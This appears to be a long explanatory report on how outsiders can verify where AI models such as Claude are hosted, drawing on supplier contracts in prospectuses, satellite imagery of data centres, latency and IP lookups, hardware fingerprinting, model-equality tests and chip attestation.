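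Before October, Anthropic had no public filings, so outsiders relied on other companies' documents. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found a July filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company, that recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf will deliver that capacity in 2027 and 2028, so the lease doesn't show where Claude runs now. Details of another arrangement, in which a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, were spread across four other companies' filings. Anthropic's deal with CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

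### Anthropic's contracts with four suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus made this much easier. The table gives the terms for the three large clouds as of the 2 November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The terms for SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that Anthropic names as its supplier, come from the October version, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

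| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
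| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once an initial period has ended |

The first three amounts, stated as "at least", are minimums that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. The SpaceXAI figure, stated as "up to", is a maximum, and Anthropic could pay far less. Zinner warns that the sum of such amounts is not the total Anthropic must pay regardless of how much it uses.

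Anthropic would owe Google the minimum payment even if Google's machines stood idle, so evidence of payment is not quite evidence of use. However, a developer short of computing capacity is very unlikely to pay for machines and leave them idle for long.

The dates also need care because a contract's signing, first use and first minimum payment can happen at different times. Anthropic signed its Microsoft contract in November 2025, but its minimum spending period began a year later. In between, Anthropic announced that Azure would provide infrastructure for all its products. Sean adds that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Work that Anthropic sends to Microsoft could therefore run on chips that Microsoft does not own.

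Figures in a preliminary prospectus can quickly go out of date. The October version gave the Google minimum as about $114.5 billion, almost $7 billion less than in the amendment a week later. Anthropic's total commitments also rose, from $895.4 billion on 2 November to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Press reports can be even harder to reconcile. An earlier report put the Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years, and Zinner could not establish whether that figure and the prospectus covered the same agreements.

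Some of the capacity lies outside these contracts. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, with Google as one of several providers. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it is also leasing equipment in data centres that partners run, and Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. As this programme grows, verifying where some of Anthropic's work runs will depend less on identifying a cloud provider and more on identifying the company that runs the data centre.

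### The Colossus contract in two prospectuses

Anthropic's and SpaceX's prospectuses both describe the contract between them, so the two accounts can be compared. SpaceX's prospectus of 20 May 2026 lists a fee of $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over the full term.

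Anthropic's October prospectus gives a maximum of $120.5 billion, because Anthropic and SpaceXAI signed more deals between May and October. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to have delivered all the capacity in December 2026, when it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Anyone relying on the May document would underestimate the monthly payment by more than half.

The October document also adds initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, before either side can use the 90-day exit that Willison quoted from SpaceX's prospectus. It isn't clear whether the companies agreed to these periods later or SpaceX left them out of its summary. If either company gave notice as soon as it could, the last of the agreements would end around June 2027, roughly two years early. A customer who has established that Anthropic uses Colossus today would need to check again in summer 2027.

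### Eighteen ties, four named by both sides

Most of Anthropic's suppliers and investors also file with the SEC, so in principle their documents should mention the same relationships as Anthropic's. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) tested this by comparing Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its counterparties had filed in 2026. It counted 18 ties, treating Google's shareholding and Google's cloud contract as two separate ties.

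| Who names the other party | Ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the counterparty | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither side | 2 | CoreWeave |

An outsider who had read only Anthropic's prospectus would have missed six of the 18 ties, including Akamai, an internet infrastructure company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. The contract is about 1.3% of Anthropic's total commitments, but at about $1.66 billion a year over seven years, it equals 39% of Akamai's revenue. Akamai described the agreement in its 8-K as "no longer immaterial in amount or significance to the Company".

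Cape Fear Advisors then looked at seven supply commitments to see whether their size was related to whether the supplier named Anthropic. It measured size by dividing each commitment's yearly value by the supplier's annual revenue.

| Supplier | Yearly value as a share of its revenue | Does it name Anthropic in a 2026 filing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% | Yes |
| SpaceX | 63% | Yes in its prospectus; "Customer B" in its quarterly report |
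| Akamai | 39% | Yes, including in its quarterly report |
| Broadcom | 39% | Yes in an 8-K; "our customer" in its quarterly report |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 4.1% | No; it refers to "a private company" |
| Microsoft | 2.1% | No |
| Amazon | 1.5% | Yes, including in its quarterly report |

Except for Amazon, suppliers named Anthropic if the contract was large for them and did not if it was small, as expected if companies mainly name a customer when the contract is material to them. The pattern was clearer in documents triggered by a particular event, such as a share sale or a major contract. In quarterly reports, contract size was a poor guide to whether a supplier named Anthropic, since Broadcom and SpaceX had both gone back to describing it without its name.

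Seven companies are too few to establish a threshold, especially with none between 4.1% and 39%. Amazon may have named Anthropic because of its investment in Anthropic, which it valued at $238.7 billion at the end of September, but one case isn't enough to tell. The count of 18 is also probably too low, because the comparison misses any contract that neither side has mentioned publicly, and some suppliers don't file with the SEC.

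The results suggest that outsiders should spend more time on small suppliers' filings than on the largest clouds'. Google's contract with Anthropic is worth about ten times as much a year as Akamai's, but only Akamai's filings name Anthropic. So if Microsoft's or Alphabet's filings don't name a developer, that is almost no evidence that the developer doesn't use their clouds.

An unnamed party is sometimes easy to identify from the amounts disclosed. Alphabet reports a $20.0 billion commitment to "a private company", and according to Anthropic's prospectus, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion of further financing from Google. A reader who compares the two documents can easily infer that the private company is Anthropic. Matching is riskier when the amount is less distinctive or when a cloud provider has several customers of similar size.

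Cape Fear Advisors found the CoreWeave deal only in an investor presentation and in press releases that CoreWeave had "furnished" to the SEC. Companies face less legal liability for furnished material than for a formal filing. The deal may be real, but an outsider should give this evidence somewhat less weight than Akamai's 8-K.

### What Anthropic spends on research and on serving

Contracts with suppliers seldom specify what the machines are for. Anthropic's accounts give some information on this, but it is hard to combine with the contracts. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that most of this went to research and development, and an estimated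 less than a third to serving Claude's customers. Serving therefore cost less than about $3 billion.

This split is by purpose, not provider. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion with Cloud A and $3 billion with Cloud B, and reports that $6 billion of the total went to research and $3 billion to serving. At least two very different arrangements fit those figures.

| | Research at A | Serving at A | Research at B | Serving at B |
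|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | $6 billion | None | None | $3 billion |
| Second arrangement | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | None |

Cloud B handles every customer's requests in the first arrangement and none in the second. Published totals can't be used to tell which arrangement is in place. "Research" includes experiments as well as training.

Outsiders have to rely on announcements to learn whether a developer uses a provider for training or serving. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity "to train and run its Claude models". That description covers both tasks but doesn't specify how much capacity each would get. Information about the use of Colossus also comes from public remarks. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals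 Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that most of the capacity would go to serving.

Filings can also show that an announcement is vague. In a funding announcement carried by GIC, the Singaporean state investment fund, Anthropic called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner". But under the minimums in the November amendment, Anthropic owes Google an average of about $16.5 billion a year and Amazon about $11.0 billion. "Primary" may refer to something other than spending, or Anthropic may plan to spend well above the minimum with Amazon. The phrase is reasonable evidence that Anthropic trains on Amazon's machines, but it is poor evidence of how much training Anthropic does on them.

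### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

A contract can cover capacity that nobody has built, so researchers examine the sites to find out what exists. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group does this for its database of AI data centres. The group finds candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier work. It then studies commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures for each site, and uses models to estimate the site's electrical power, computing capacity and cost.

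Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look for in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove it are large and usually stand outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says that these machines make big sites hard to hide, and that combining images with permits and hardware specifications allows estimates of capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

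Suppose a satellite image of a data center shows 100 chillers, each able to remove 2.5 megawatts of heat, and a fifth of them are spares. The other 80 can remove 200 megawatts, so the computers inside probably use no more than about 200 megawatts. Working out how much computing that power supports is harder, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a site in Nebraska, estimated that the site had 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the computing capacity of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expected 395 megawatts and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028. At the 2026 ratio of computing capacity to power, the 200-megawatt building in the example would hold the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s, compared with about 460,000 at the 2028 ratio. An image shows the cooling equipment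 but not the chips, so the estimate depends heavily on what researchers know about deliveries and the age of the site.

Permits can reveal a site before satellite images show much. Most data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, and the owner often needs a state air-quality permit to run them. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* lists public records of this kind in Virginia, Texas and California. In the Texas database, Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center, so a search for "OpenAI" or "Stargate" might have missed them.

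Dated images help establish when a site started operating. Epoch AI judged that the first two buildings at the Abilene site were probably fully operational, based on a high-resolution image taken on 26 September 2025. The group used land-use maps, gas turbine permits, and satellite and aerial images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 691 megawatts, according to TechSpot.

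### How far off the estimates can be

Errors grow when researchers move from estimating the size of a building to estimating how much computing a particular developer uses. Epoch AI publishes ranges for developers' computing, each of which it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The ranges below are for December 2025, measured in the equivalent of H100 chips.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Distance from the centre |
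|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 10% below to 14% above |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 28% below to 25% above |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 29% below to 44% above |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 36% below to 61% above |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, perhaps because it mostly ran its models at a few large sites of its own. Google DeepMind's range is wide because Google owns a huge number of chips and outsiders don't know how it divides them among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI has published its total power use, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. This helps with the overall estimate, but OpenAI's total isn't broken down by supplier.

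Trackers also disagree. Epoch AI expected Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, whereas the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily settle such a disagreement. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and Epoch AI's method is public but doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

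Some of the evidence is also less independent than it looks. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating at one site. Epoch based this partly on an image in which the gas turbines looked connected and partly on tweets by Elon Musk. The image is evidence that the site had power, but the number of chips seems to depend largely on Musk's claims.

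Public evidence is also incomplete. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, and it was expanding its search. Local disclosure laws vary, so some sites have few public records. A developer could also rent part of an ordinary-looking data centre, which would be much harder to identify than a new campus with its own power station. The absence of a known site linking a developer to a provider is therefore only weak evidence that the developer doesn't use that provider.

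### Tenants and models

Satellite images can't identify a data center's tenant, so researchers rely on filings, announcements or news reports, and sometimes have to guess. Epoch AI lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha, but labels the user "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Google could be using the chips for DeepMind's models, renting them to cloud customers such as Anthropic, or both.

The strongest public cases combine several kinds of evidence. At Abilene, news reports connect Oracle's lease with OpenAI, and images show the buildings going up and beginning to operate. A researcher who also had the permits could check the amount of power against the contract. Together, these sources make it very likely that OpenAI has used Oracle's machines there since 2025, though no single document establishes all of it.

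The model is much harder to identify, because a building looks the same from above whether its tenant is training a model or serving one. SpaceX's prospectus names Grok 5 at Colossus II, but neither the contract passage nor an overhead photograph identifies a version of Claude.

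## Testing a model service from outside

Customers can also test a model service directly, without the developer's help. They can look up the network address that responds, time the reply, and examine the text for traces of the machine that produced it. These tests apply only to serving, and none of the tests below can trace a finished model back to the site where the developer trained it.

### Looking up the address

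Before a program calls a web address, it looks up the matching numerical IP address in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish the IP address ranges their clouds use, mostly with the region for each range. For other addresses, public registries list the organisation that holds the range.

Suppose a law firm looks up the IP address of its contract-review tool and finds that it is in Amazon's range for Ireland. This is good evidence that the toolmaker's own server is in Amazon's Irish region, but not of where the model runs, because the server sends each contract to the model's developer over a second connection that the firm can't see.

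The lookup is even less informative if the service uses a content delivery network, a group of servers in many cities that accept connections on a website's behalf, block attacks, and forward the remaining requests to the website's own machines. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for both OpenAI and Anthropic, runs one of the largest. When a service is behind Cloudflare, the lookup returns a Cloudflare address, and only Cloudflare and its client know the address of the machine behind it. Cloudflare also uses the same IP address in many cities at once, so customers in Vienna and Sydney can connect to one address and reach different machines. Cloudflare's replies usually include a code for the city where the connection entered its network, but this doesn't show where the model runs.

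Old DNS records sometimes reveal the server a company used before it joined a content delivery network. For an AI service, that server would probably be a gateway, which can pass requests to several clouds.

An address is more useful when the customer buys directly from a cloud provider. Bedrock's web addresses contain the name of an AWS region and lead to Amazon's machines. But they identify only the region that received the request, and cross-region serving may run the request in another region.

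### The distance limit from delay

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and no message on a fibre network can travel faster. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the customer sent the request, the signal spent at most t/2 milliseconds travelling each way on average, so the machine that replied is at most 200 × t/2 = 100t km away.

If the Vienna translation agency measures a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the machine that answered is within 1,000 km. That distance includes Frankfurt, about 600 km away, but excludes Stockholm, at about 1,240 km. It also includes Zurich, so the agency can't yet rule out a machine outside the EU. If it rents a server in Frankfurt and measures a round trip of 1 millisecond from there, the machine is within 100 km of Frankfurt, which excludes Zurich.

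Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so the machine is usually much closer than the limit. Microwave links and hollow-core fibre carry signals faster than ordinary fibre, at close to 300 km per millisecond. A limit that holds for every route is therefore 150t km, which would put Stockholm back within range of Vienna.

The main difficulty is that the quickest reply comes from the first machine a program connects to, which may be a Cloudflare server or a relay in the customer's own city rather than the machine running the model. A developer could put a relay in Frankfurt and run the model in Virginia, and the agency would still measure a reply time of 1 millisecond.

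The agency could instead time the first word of the model's answer. Unless a relay has stored the answer in advance, it can't return that word until the request has reached the model, so the delay gives a valid upper limit on the distance to the model. But the delay includes computation time, which makes the limit very wide. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured about 65 milliseconds before a small model, Llama 3 8B, began its answer on a single Nvidia H100. At 100 km per millisecond, this adds 6,500 km to the limit, which is more than the distance from Frankfurt to New York. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a delay of 200 milliseconds or more doesn't rule out any location.

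Subtracting an estimate of the computing time doesn't reliably show where a model is running, because the same delay can fit different locations. If an answer begins after 150 milliseconds, a nearby machine may have computed for almost all of that time, or a faster machine in New York may have computed for less than 90 milliseconds. Repeating the test and taking the shortest time removes some of the delay from queues and busy networks, but not the computing time. Location checks in which the chip signs a quick reply avoid much of this delay, but they require cooperation.

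Delay can therefore show that an answer came from nearby, but not that it came from far away, since any machine can respond slowly.

### How arithmetic reveals the hardware

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by adding 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5 and rounding to a whole number each time. Starting with the first two numbers gives 101 and then 102, while starting with the last two gives 1 and then 101. Different chips and serving programs split up and order their sums differently, and a language model does billions of additions for each token.

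Most of these differences are tiny and leave the text unchanged. But when two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked a small Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an Nvidia A100 with one set of software, the model gave "Yes" a probability of about 38%. On an H100 with different software, the probability was about 56%, enough to change the answer.

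Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to identify hardware in this way. One of their methods searched for "border inputs", which lie so close to the boundary between two answers that the hardware or number format determines the result. For example, they altered an image so that the same model labelled it a frog in one number format and a plane in another. The method worked for image classifiers but was unstable for language models.

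For language models, the researchers asked for random words and collected the scores the model gave to the most likely tokens. They split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, the three parts a computer uses to store such a number, and trained a classifier to recognise each system's patterns. When they could run a copy of the model on each candidate system, the classifier picked the right combination of chip, number format and software from 18 possibilities 83.9% of the time. In a set-up closer to a commercial service, on rented cloud servers, it was right 99.1% of the time. They could also tell Amazon's Inferentia chips from AMD's and Nvidia's.

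The results were much weaker without access to the model. When the researchers trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, its average accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. This test covered only four number formats, not different chips. It still used the models' scores, which many services don't return. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI's API could return scores for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

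Wimbauer and colleagues removed the need for scores. They prompt a model to recall a rare string of characters, answer thousands of yes-or-no questions, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times. They trained classifiers on the answers from 30 systems built from four serving programs, six versions of a central calculation, and three Nvidia chips. Accuracy depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

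| Test | What the tester sees | What it tells apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, with a copy of the model | Scores | 18 combinations of chip, format and software | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, without one | Scores | Four number formats | 22.7% to 60.3% | 25% |
| Wimbauer and colleagues, temperature 0 | Text | Three chips | 100% | 33% |
| Wimbauer and colleagues, temperature 0.3 to 0.9 | Text | Three chips | 58% to 78% | 33% |

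At temperature 0, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify the chip, the serving program and the central calculation. When the outputs were random, the testers had to send each prompt many times and take a majority vote. They also had to know the temperature. When the service used a different temperature from the training data, accuracy for the chip dropped to between 34% and 42%, barely better than guessing.

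Both methods work by comparison, so the tester must first build a working example of each system that might be in use. That is easy for an open-weight model on standard software. For Claude or GPT models, outsiders have neither the weights nor the serving programs, and Wimbauer and colleagues concede that their method may not work at all against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some chips also leave the same traces. Zhang and colleagues could not tell apart two similar Nvidia chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. A provider that wants to hide its hardware can add a little random noise to its scores or limit how many prompts each customer can send.

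### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Other researchers have asked whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), another early work, compared answers from commercial endpoints with answers from Meta's published Llama weights. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.

A single answer can't settle the matter, because the same model can give many different answers to one question. The researchers therefore collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the reference and the endpoint. They then measured how similar the answers were, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

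MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples)

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference returns "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, and the endpoint returns each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the reference matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the endpoint also returned "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, the MMD would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.

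For longer answers, the researchers counted the positions at which two texts had the same character or token. Even two samples from the same model produce a small MMD by chance, so they worked out how large it would normally be and flagged an endpoint only if its MMD was larger than chance could easily explain. In simulations with models known to be altered, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of cases.

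In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per test, and 11 differed from the reference. All of Perplexity's endpoints and several of Amazon's failed, while those of Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The researchers didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

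A company can fail the test without having cheated. Providers often use quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. They may also add a hidden watermark to the text or misconfigure the software. A pass doesn't show whose machines the model runs on, since a faithful copy of Llama should pass wherever it runs.

### Substitution in 2025 and 2026

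Later work tested these methods against providers that try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues considered a provider that sends some requests to the advertised model and others to a cheaper, quantized copy. When the copy answered only a fifth of the requests, the equality test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. They also trained programs to distinguish text written by quantized models from text written by the originals, but these did no better than chance.

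Honest services can also fail these tests. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature 0 to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the answers never matched exactly. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose temperatures, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them, so a test against a single reference can wrongly flag an ordinary setting as a different model. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a completely different model 78% of the time and a slight change of temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning had changed.

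Bruckner (2026) used much shorter answers in *One Token Is Enough*, asking 165 models on OpenRouter for a random colour or a number between 1 and 100, among other things. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

Bruckner's survey also gives some of the best evidence on how much the provider matters, because OpenRouter records which host answered. He measured the distance between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of a sample from one model, 0.23 between the same model at two providers, and 0.46 between two different models. Of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, ten gave answers that were further apart than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The distance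 between GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI was 0.39.

A model's answers can thus vary with the provider, though the cause is unclear. Bruckner lists updated weights, quantization and caching among the innocent explanations. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that text alone can show that a service behaves differently from a reference, but not which part of the service changed or why.

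Wu and colleagues at Tencent also describe a provider that recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model, while a cheaper one handles everything else. A provider hiding where it runs a model could likewise send suspected tests to the approved region. Using new questions for each test makes this harder, but the provider can still look for requests that resemble tests. Bruckner's prompts are harder to spot because they look like ordinary questions, although hundreds of requests for a random colour might still attract attention.

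### Watching for changes over time

Customers without a reference copy can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply and the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely tokens. These values vary between requests, so the test compares averages over several requests. In experiments on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

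At the price of GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the equality test. The researchers found seven changes across 36 endpoints at the cloud provider Nebius and two across four at Azure. A change of hardware can trigger the test, but so can new software or new weights, and the researchers chose not to try to distinguish them. Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned the probabilities the test needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only text. It sends prompts for which two tokens are almost tied, similar to the border inputs that Zhang and colleagues used.

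Suppose a customer runs such a test on Anthropic's API and sees a clear change on 3 June. If Anthropic also added a cloud provider to its subprocessor list that week, the two facts together suggest that the customer's requests may have moved. The change alone is weak evidence of a move, because developers often update their serving software. The test could also miss a move between similar machines.

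### Checking a computation despite randomness

The randomness in a model's answers comes mostly from numbers that the serving software generates from a starting value, or seed. A checker with the seed and the weights can repeat the calculation and see whether it would have chosen the same tokens. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had done what it promised. The rest differed because of rounding. For each mismatch, the method measures how far the provider's token was from being the checker's choice, so a near tie counts for little and a token that should have had no chance counts for a lot. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected a model quantized to four bits.

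Karvonen and colleagues treat differences between chips as noise that their test should ignore. They set the threshold using honest runs on several systems, including Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, so that a provider wouldn't fail just for using different machines. A pass therefore supports the claim that the right model ran with the right settings, but it doesn't show whose machines ran it. Allowing for several kinds of chip also made small faults harder to detect. On one larger model, the standard version of the test could no longer reliably detect when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

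A customer of a closed model cannot use this method because it requires the model's weights. But a developer has its own weights and could use the method to check a cloud provider that serves its model.

Serving is also becoming more predictable. A model's rounding can depend on which other customers' requests a chip is processing at the same time, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have recently adopted ways to prevent this. With the same model, software and chip, the same request can then produce exactly the same result. This should make hardware tests on open-weight models more sensitive, because other customers' requests could no longer explain a mismatch. Testers would still need further tests to establish whether the chip, the software or the model was different.

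### From a chip to a provider

Even a perfect test for the type of chip would often not identify the provider. Several of the cloud infrastructure suppliers on OpenAI's list rent out Nvidia H100s, and a chip's arithmetic doesn't depend on who owns it. Zhang and colleagues rely on this because their method assumes that testers can rent the same hardware that the service uses.

Suppose a developer sends 60 of every 100 requests to Cloud A, which uses only H100s, and 40 to Cloud B, which runs 20 on H100s and 20 on A100s. If a perfect test shows that a request ran on an H100, it is one of 80 such requests, 60 of which went to Cloud A. The customer's confidence that Cloud A handled the request therefore rises only from 60% to 75%. If the test shows an A100, the request must have gone to Cloud B.

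If the test is right 80% of the time for each chip, it reports an A100 for 12 of Cloud A's 60 requests, all by mistake, and for 20 of Cloud B's 40, four of them by mistake. An A100 report would have identified Cloud B with certainty if the test were perfect, but now it gives Cloud B a probability of 20 in 32, or about 63%. The customer would also have to know how each cloud divides its work between chips, which developers don't publish.

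Chips that few companies offer, such as Trainium and TPUs, are better clues to the provider, which is why the Thai greetings of 2025 pointed to Google. TPUs will point less clearly to Google if other companies run them for Anthropic, as Anthropic plans.

A customer could also try to recognise a provider's whole system rather than its chips. Several clouds sell Claude on machines they run themselves, so the customer could collect answers from each and see which most resemble those from Anthropic's own API. Bruckner's results suggest that such differences can be large enough to measure. But the software Anthropic runs on the Amazon machines it operates may differ from the software Amazon uses for Bedrock. A poor match with Bedrock would therefore not rule out Amazon, and a good match might mean only that two companies had chosen the same settings.

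## Proof from the hardware

The tests in the previous section rely on incidental traces that a chip leaves in a model's answers. Many AI chips can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which device is answering and what software it is running. The machine's operator cannot easily fake the statement as long as the chip's signing key stays secret.

### How a chip identifies itself

Attestation uses a pair of digital keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but not produce new ones. The details vary between chips, but the usual steps are as follows.

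1. During manufacture, the maker puts a unique private key into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The chip stores these fingerprints.
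3. The verifier, which could be a customer's program or an auditor, sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints and the random number. An operator can't pass off last month's report as today's, because it would contain the wrong number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and the certificate against the maker's own public key. It also checks that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate. Finally, it compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

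Nvidia runs a service that does the last step for its own chips. The service compares each report with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia creates those values when it builds the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

A pass shows that a genuine chip with known software answered the verifier. An operator could still keep one approved machine to answer challenges and process the customer's data on another. To prevent this, the approved software creates a key pair, and the chip includes the public key in the signed report. The customer then encrypts the request with that key, so only software on the machine that signed the report can read it.

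### From a device to a hosting claim

Attestation identifies a device and some software, which settles less of a hosting claim than it might seem to.

| Part of the claim | What a basic report shows | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The serving program, but not the weights it loads later | A fingerprint of the weights in the report |
| Task | Which program is loaded | Approved software that can only serve |
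| Provider | Who made the chip | A register of who owns and rents each chip |
| Place | Nothing | A location check |
| Period | The moment of the reply | Regular reports throughout the period |

If a cloud provider moved a rack of chips from Frankfurt to Virginia, the reports could stay the same. They would also stay the same if the provider ended one developer's lease and rented the rack to another developer using the same software.

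Adding a fingerprint of the weights would help customers of closed models. A developer could publish the fingerprint of a Claude or GPT model without revealing anything useful about the weights, and customers could then check whether two clouds were serving the same version. But a quantized copy has a different fingerprint, so the developer would have to publish one for every version it serves.

### Private serving at Apple and Google

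Attestation is most useful as part of confidential computing, which isolates or encrypts data while a processor is working on it so the machine's operator cannot read it. Attestation lets a customer check that this protection is on before sending any data.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request for a group of Apple's servers and sends it only if their attested software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the logged software for researchers to inspect, and designed the servers to keep nothing from a request after answering it. Users can export a report listing the requests their phone has sent to Private Cloud Compute.

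This is stronger evidence than a supplier list, because the phone checks the server before sending it data. If Apple secretly installed different software on the server, phones would not send data to it. However, Apple makes the phone, the server chips and the software that does the check, so users still have to trust Apple or the researchers who examine its work. The report also doesn't show which building the server was in.

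Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for some features of its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on TPUs inside a protected environment, and the machines check one another's attestation before they exchange data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google. As with Apple, one company supplies the phone's software, the chips and the cloud.

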